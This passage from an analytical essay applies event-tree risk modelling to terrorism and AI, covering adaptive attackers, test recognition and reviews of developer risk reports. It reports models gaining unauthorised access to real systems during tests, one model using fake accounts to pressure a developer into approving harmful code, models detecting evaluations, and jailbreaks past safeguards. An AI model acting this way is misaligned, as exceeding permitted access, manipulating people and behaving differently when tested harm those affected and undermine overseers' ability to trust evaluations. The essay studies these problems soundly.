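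DHS also thought the alternative unrealistic, because it assumes that terrorists know which early choices will eventually do the most harm. Even the US government's elaborate models couldn't always predict this. A realistic decision model would need data on what terrorists *believe* an attack will achieve, and DHS had none. Terrorists' objectives may also be too complicated to reduce to one quantity that they maximise.

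Both sides had a stake in the dispute. DHS was defending its own work, and it pointed out that Parnell had spent the previous year presenting the proposed replacement at conferences. To support its case, DHS commissioned a technical note from Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt and polled other specialists, including John Garrick, co-author of the 1981 definition of risk as a table of scenarios. From the note and the poll, DHS concluded that experts disagreed about using event trees for terrorism and that this disagreement did not justify discarding the assessment.

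Ezell, von Winterfeldt and others developed the defence in a 2010 article. They use the formula

Risk = P(attack) × P(success | attack) × consequence

and argue that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, for terrorists as much as for earthquakes or machines. On this view, an event tree remains useful as long as its probabilities reflect the adversary's reasoning.

They have a point. An expert who understood the criminal group would have given the bank a 100% chance of being the target before it was protected, and the tree would have shown the correct 60%. But if someone uses the same tree to judge the protection and leaves that 100% unchanged, the success rate appears to fall to 20%, which is further from the true 50% than the fixed 50/50 tree's estimate was.

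To avoid this, the analyst has to ask the expert again for each defence under consideration. An event tree can hold the answers if it branches on the defence first and makes all later probabilities conditional on it. But a full tree for one agent in the 2006 assessment needed at least 5,448 probabilities, so comparing ten defences could take more than 54,000. A decision model needs far fewer because it derives the attacker's choices from an assumed goal, but the analyst then has to justify that goal.

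### What the attacker can find out

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown, who had served on the review committee, and Cox (2011) reply directly to Ezell and colleagues. They imagine experts ranking five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who knows the ranking. If the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, he will carry out the third, so any ranking the experts produce will be wrong. If another attacker tries whatever the experts think is most likely to succeed, any ranking will come true, even one from a random number generator.

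Keeping the ranking secret would prevent this, but attackers can also do research of their own. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. The best choice depends on what the attacker can learn before acting:

| What the attacker can learn first | Lives saved by defending only against B | Lives saved by defending against both |
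|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B will work | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether each will work | 378,000 | 576,000 |

Suppose an attacker can choose between plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. An attacker who can't learn anything before choosing will always try B, so the defender should concentrate on B. An attacker who can test B first will switch to A the 40% of the time that B fails, which makes it better to defend against both plans. A defender who knows both probabilities exactly may still choose badly without knowing whether the attacker can test B.

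Brown and Cox add that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can test both plans, because an attacker who finds that neither works will give up. This seems to be wrong on their own figures. Attempts become rarer when the attacker can test both plans, but the chance of a successful attack rises to 72%, from 60% with no research.

Good records of past attacks don't solve the problem either. Brown and Cox invent a history in which elite attackers nearly always use method A and ordinary ones mostly use method B:

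| Attackers | Success rate of method A | Success rate of method B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 10% |
| All together | 46% | 11% |

B works better than A for both groups, and looks worse overall only because elite attackers have rarely tried it. A defender who sees only the bottom row will therefore protect against A. If that protection pushes elite attackers towards B, they will succeed more often than before. Records of AI misuse could mislead in the same way if they don't separate skilled criminals from amateurs.

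Brown and Cox recommend considering all the probabilities consistent with what the attacker might know, then choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. This is safe but can be expensive, since it may guard against attackers who know far more than any real ones do.

Adversarial risk analysis is a compromise. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes it as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis, which doesn't assume that each side knows what the other knows. The defender puts probabilities on the attacker's goals and beliefs, and calculates the attacker's choice from those. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the criminal group notices the bank's new protection. If it notices, it attacks the insurer and succeeds half the time. If it doesn't, it attacks the bank and succeeds 20% of the time. The overall chance of success is

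0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41

which lies between the fixed tree's 35% and the worst case of 50%. It also answers part of DHS's objection, because the attacker no longer has to be all-knowing. But the 70% is another expert's guess.

The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Parnell and colleagues at West Point still wanted probabilistic methods for attackers' capabilities, targets' weaknesses and the consequences of an attack, and DHS planned to explore decision models. An analyst can keep fixed probabilities for events that nobody chooses and work out the attacker's choices from what the attacker wants and knows.

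### Snapshots of AI misuse

Most models of AI misuse, including SaferAI's cyber scenarios, follow one attack path at a time against defences that stay the same. This is reasonable for estimating current harm, but it is a problem when a developer or regulator uses the model to predict what a new safeguard would achieve.

The same can happen with two AI models in place of the bank and the insurer. If one company makes its model refuse more requests for help with fraud, some criminals will switch to another company's model. The first company's tree would correctly show that fewer criminals succeed with its model. But a regulator who added up such trees from every company would overestimate the fall in fraud, because each tree leaves out the criminals who arrive from other companies' models.

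Attackers can also study AI safeguards unusually easily. A terrorist can seldom rehearse an attack on a port without attracting attention, but anyone with an account can try many wordings of a request to a chatbot, and anyone who has downloaded a model can experiment on it in private. These attackers are therefore more like those in the bottom row of Brown and Cox's table of lives saved, where concentrating the defence on one plan did worst.

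Failed attempts can make later ones more likely to succeed. Suppose a group tries 20 times to break into a company, with a 5% chance each time. A static model gives

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

as the chance of at least one success. If the group learns a little from every failure, and its chance rises by half a percentage point each time, the figure is about 0.87.

Defenders learn as well. Suppose the group doesn't improve but makes one attempt a day, and after five days the company patches the weakness, which cuts the chance per attempt to 1%. The chance of at least one success is then

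1 − 0.95⁵ × 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.33

If an AI tool lets the group work four times as fast and changes nothing else, all 20 attempts come before the patch, and the chance returns to 0.64. A static model with 20 attempts at 5% each would show no uplift, because neither number has changed. If the company also uses AI and patches four times as fast, the chance falls back to 0.33. A model without dates can't represent this race, which may determine whether attackers or defenders benefit more from AI.

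### Adding time, responses and simulated attackers

The smallest improvement is to add a time to each step, such as how many days an attacker needs to prepare and how soon a defender is likely to notice, so that the analyst can compare the two. This roughly doubles the number of estimates, since each step needs a duration as well as a probability, and there is little data on how long attackers take. Sparse evidence can still be somewhat useful. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks, Elicitation, and Data Embedding for Secure Environments* combines patchy data with expert judgment to track violent plots, so that police can update their estimates as new signs appear.

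Modelling defenders' responses requires more structure. Computer security specialists already use attack trees, which resemble fault trees with the attacker's goal at the top, and attack-defence trees, which add countermeasures and show which routes each one blocks. But representing the full cycle of attack, patch and new attack takes a loop, and *Continuous Quantitative Risk Management in Smart Grids Using Attack Defense Trees* explains that most researchers have avoided loops because the number of possible situations grows so quickly. Ten safeguards, each patched or unpatched and each known or unknown to the attacker, already produce 4¹⁰ situations, or more than a million.

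Agent-based simulation avoids listing them all, because each simulated attacker or defender only needs a few simple rules. Suppose groups start evenly divided between the protected bank and the insurer. If each group stays with a target after a success and switches after a failure, the groups' overall success rate rises from the fixed tree's 35% and settles at about 38%. If they also tell one another which target is easier, it climbs towards 50%. Unlike the fixed tree and the decision model, a simulation can show how quickly attackers change targets. But the result depends on the rules, and few people have observed how criminals decide when to give up on a target or whom to tell.

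A company that can't afford any of this can still hire a red team, people who play the attackers. The National Research Council recommends red teams as a fairly cheap way to learn what a defender has overlooked, but warns that they don't show by themselves which defence is worth the money. It would help the email company to tell the team about the new web-page filter before the exercise starts. If the team switches to misleading emails and gets as many past the agent as it used to with web pages, the company will know that the filter didn't achieve the 0.00018 reduction.

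## Do branch probabilities hold when the AI system itself changes?

The email company can test the agent as well as the filter around it. Its engineers could write 1,000 customer emails, give them to the agent, and count how often it tries to send a record to the wrong person. That would give them a measurement, which most branches in an AI risk tree lack. But the measurement would apply only to the agent they tested, under the conditions of the test.

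### No failures in 1,000 runs

Suppose the agent handles all 1,000 emails correctly. Its true failure rate is probably small, but it need not be zero. If the agent fails on each email with probability p, the chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is roughly

p = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three and use the result as an upper bound. For 1,000 runs the bound is 0.3%.

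Whether 0.3% is low depends on how many emails the agent handles. At 5,000 a month, it allows up to 15 failures. The data-leak tree gives the agent only a 0.02 chance of misreading an instruction in a whole month, or about four in a million per email. To support that figure with tests alone, the engineers would need to test the agent on about 750,000 emails without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the test emails resemble real ones. Suppose a tenth of real emails are in languages that nobody thought to test. For all the engineers know, the agent fails on every one of them, so the bound becomes

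0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.10

The bound is also correct only if the engineers notice every failure. If they catch only half, it doubles to 0.6%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily people can miss failures. The company searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. The search had overlooked a set of records that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

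### New versions, new tools and new abilities

If the company replaces the model behind its agent, it will have 1,000 test runs of the old version and none of the new one. An analyst who thinks the two are similar could count each old run as a tenth of a new one. That would leave the equivalent of 100 runs and a bound of 3%, but the one-tenth weight is a guess.

AI developers make this kind of inference too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that the company's newer ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against their developers' intentions. It also acknowledges that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

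New tools can change a branch's probability even when the model stays the same. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 36%.

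In an event tree, the 21% belongs after two branches, "the model has internet access" and "the cyber safeguards are off". An analyst can't infer much from it about a model with the safeguards on. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, so its later results belong on a different branch.

An analyst can also be wrong about which branch applies. In the four incidents Anthropic found, the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. An analyst drawing an event tree for those tests would have put the models on the "no internet" branch.

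Growing ability is harder to allow for, because a weak model can pass a safety test simply by being unable to do the harmful thing. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model completes each with probability 0.4, given success at the ones before. It completes the whole attack about once in 10,000 attempts, so 1,000 runs would probably show no successes at all. If a new version completes each step with probability 0.8, the figure is

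0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about one attempt in nine. The ability at each step has only doubled. Testers who had recorded how far the old model got would have had some warning, while those who recorded only complete attacks would have had none.

Tests can also be too easy to measure a model's full ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that view partly on general trends and information from Anthropic.

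### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a pump, an AI model might perform better because it is being watched. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also said its newer models can often tell when they are in a test.

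Suppose the 96% applied to the 1,000 test runs of the email agent. If one assumes that only runs without the thought are informative about real use, 40 runs remain and the rule of three gives

3 / 40 = 7.5%

which is 25 times the original bound. To get back to 0.3%, the engineers would need 25,000 runs.

The assumption is extreme. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, or believe it and still behave the same way. If the thought never affects behaviour, all 1,000 runs count and the bound is still 0.3%.

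A model may also suspect a test when it is doing real work. The models in Anthropic's four incidents had been given every reason to think so, and their actions affected real systems. If the email agent suspected a test in half of its real work, the 960 runs with the thought would be informative about that half. The overall bound would then be roughly

0.5 × 3/960 + 0.5 × 3/40 ≈ 3.9%

Even 7.5% could be too low. The 40 runs are not a random sample, because a model may be least likely to suspect a test when the task is routine and gives it little opportunity to do harm. In some of the 40, the model may also have suspected a test without writing it down. In one set of audits, Anthropic chose its main case studies from runs in which the model had not mentioned a test, but wrote that this was far from enough to rule out subtler kinds of recognition.

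Improvements are also hard to interpret when a model can recognize that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI run in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they recognized the tests.

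The right estimate for a branch probability depends on why a new model does better in tests. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 20% of test runs and a new one in 2%. If training made the new model misbehave less, 2% is a reasonable estimate for real use. If the new model is only better at recognising tests, the rate in real use could still be 20%. Repeating the same test would not show which explanation is right.

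### METR's review of Anthropic's report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* applies this sort of reasoning to whether its models could cause a catastrophe by tampering with the work of an organisation that uses them. It rates the risk from misalignment as low for the models Anthropic had by 15 July 2026. Part of the argument works like an event tree. If a model tried to do harm inside Anthropic, it would probably try more than once, some of the attempts would probably happen where Anthropic was monitoring, and Anthropic would probably detect at least one and could then limit the damage.

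Much of the argument also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at undermining the company's oversight. If that claim is wrong, the argument has a common-cause failure, because several branches and the evidence that the models are well behaved all become less reliable together.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in October that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker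 than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages but did neither. The review is therefore a check of the argument by informed outsiders, who ran no new tests of the models.

In a simplified tree, the risk is the product of three branch probabilities:

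P(catastrophe) = P(attempt) × P(able | attempt) × P(not stopped | attempt and able)

The review leaves them with very different levels of support:

| Branch | Main evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The model attempts something catastrophic | Alignment tests, which the model may recognise | Poor |
| The model is able to carry it out | Capability tests and general trends | Fairly good for the models of July 2026 |
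| Nobody stops it | Tests of monitoring and other safeguards | Poor |

As in Barrett and Baum's tree, the total can't be higher than the lowest of the three, so METR could reasonably accept Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it.

But developers are working hardest to change the only well-supported branch. If a later model raised the middle probability from 1% to 20%, the limit on the total would also rise to 20%, even if alignment and safeguards were no worse. To keep the total at 1%, Anthropic would need good evidence for one of the other two branches, and METR thinks Anthropic doesn't have that yet.

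### How fast the inputs age

By the time METR published its review, the models it covered were three months old and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5. The October verdict can't be assumed to apply to newer models, because it depended on what the July models were unable to do.

SaferAI's cybercrime models are older still, because they treat the best AI of October 2025 as the "current" level. All nine scenarios show more harm at a perfect benchmark score than at that level, so if the models are right, the October 2025 results probably understate today's risk.

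Murray and colleagues planned for this by collecting estimates at several levels of ability, so an analyst can use a new model's score to look up an estimate without asking the experts again. This stops working once a model solves every task, because a model that can barely solve them all gets the same score as one that could solve much harder tasks. The estimates also go out of date, since they depend on what attackers and defenders were like in 2025.

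Inputs can change in either direction. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way past a model's safety rules, had risen about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. The testers still got past the safeguards in every system they tested, but a tree using the older figure would have greatly overstated how easily an attacker could do the same.

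A safeguard can also stop working as intended without anybody knowing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content. After discovering the gap, it revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. A tree drawn during those months could have used careful test results for the classifiers and still been wrong, and the analyst would have had no new model or tool as a reason to recheck it.

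### Ranges, triggers and retesting

The easiest remedy is to put a range on the branch. The email company could write "0% to 7.5%" instead of "0.3%", which would show how much the estimate depends on whether the agent recognises tests. If the company would make the same decision at both ends of the range, it needs no more tests. But a range from tests of the current agent doesn't cover the next one. The company would have to estimate how much a new version might differ and widen the range to match, and the 40-fold change in AISI's figure suggests that doubling the range may not be enough.

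Ranges also widen quickly when an analyst multiplies them along a path, as the likelihood bands did, so a regulator may not be able to tell whether the total is within a limit.

Another option is to choose indicators in advance and re-estimate the branch probability when one of them crosses a set level. AI developers already have "if-then" policies, under which particular test results require particular safeguards. Murray and colleagues criticise these policies because they don't measure risk, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards are enough. That criticism matters less if indicators are used only to show when an estimate is out of date.

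The indicator has to be able to register change, though. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research have reached their ceiling, so they can no longer detect improvement. People may also disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low in July, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report, which makes it harder to follow the same indicator over time.

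The email company could use the number of informative test runs, those in which the agent doesn't mention a possible test, as an indicator. If the agent mentions a possible test in 10% of runs with one version and 96% with the next, the number of informative runs falls from 900 to 40. The cautious bound then rises from 0.33% to 7.5%, which is a good reason to revisit the branch even if the agent passes every test both times.

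Retesting at every release is the most direct remedy. The company should also retest when it gives the agent a new tool or changes its permissions, since these can matter as much as a new model. This is easy for the email agent, because the engineers can rerun the same 1,000 emails overnight and add some that use the new tool. Estimates from human experts are harder to keep up to date, because a developer may release another model in the weeks or months it takes to collect them.

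Real use provides evidence that tests can't, but that evidence has to be collected again for each model. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and worried that the model's awareness of tests had weakened the results. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, and it was more confident because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. A company most needs such a record when it releases a new model, before the public has used it.

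Jackson and colleagues call for institutions that can maintain and update risk models. Without them, a developer could easily prepare a tree once for a regulator and never update it.

### Guarantees where probabilities can't be trusted

Touzet and colleagues instead propose firm guarantees against unacceptable events in AI, while using probabilities for other risks. They looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely a failure is.

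Touzet and colleagues accept that nobody can give such guarantees for today's most advanced models. Engineers can prove things about a system when they have specified how each part works, but developers train a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until it performs well, and this doesn't give them a blueprint of its internal logic. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into verifiable AI. This is a good long-term aim, but it can't provide a branch probability for a model already in use.

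A company can get part of the benefit now by making guarantees about the ordinary software around the model. If the email company's mail server enforces the agent's limit of five records an hour, the agent can leak at most 120 a day through that server, even if it recognises tests or becomes more capable. The engineers would need to check the mail server's code, which is much simpler than the model and doesn't change when the model does.

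A guarantee covers only what somebody has specified. The company could prove that its agent writes only to people already in a conversation, but the friend copied into the email would still receive the account details. The specification is much harder to write for a catastrophe, because someone has to define the catastrophe precisely enough to prove that it can't happen.

The guarantee also depends on the system being set up as the proof assumes. In the tests where a configuration mistake had connected Anthropic's models to the internet, "the model has no internet access" would have seemed a safe assumption. In a fault tree, a guarantee therefore replaces "the agent sends out too many records" with "someone has set the limit wrongly, or another route bypasses it", so the branch's probability doesn't fall to zero. The company can check for those faults with ordinary audits, and the agent can't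 affect the results by recognising a test as long as it has no access to the settings.
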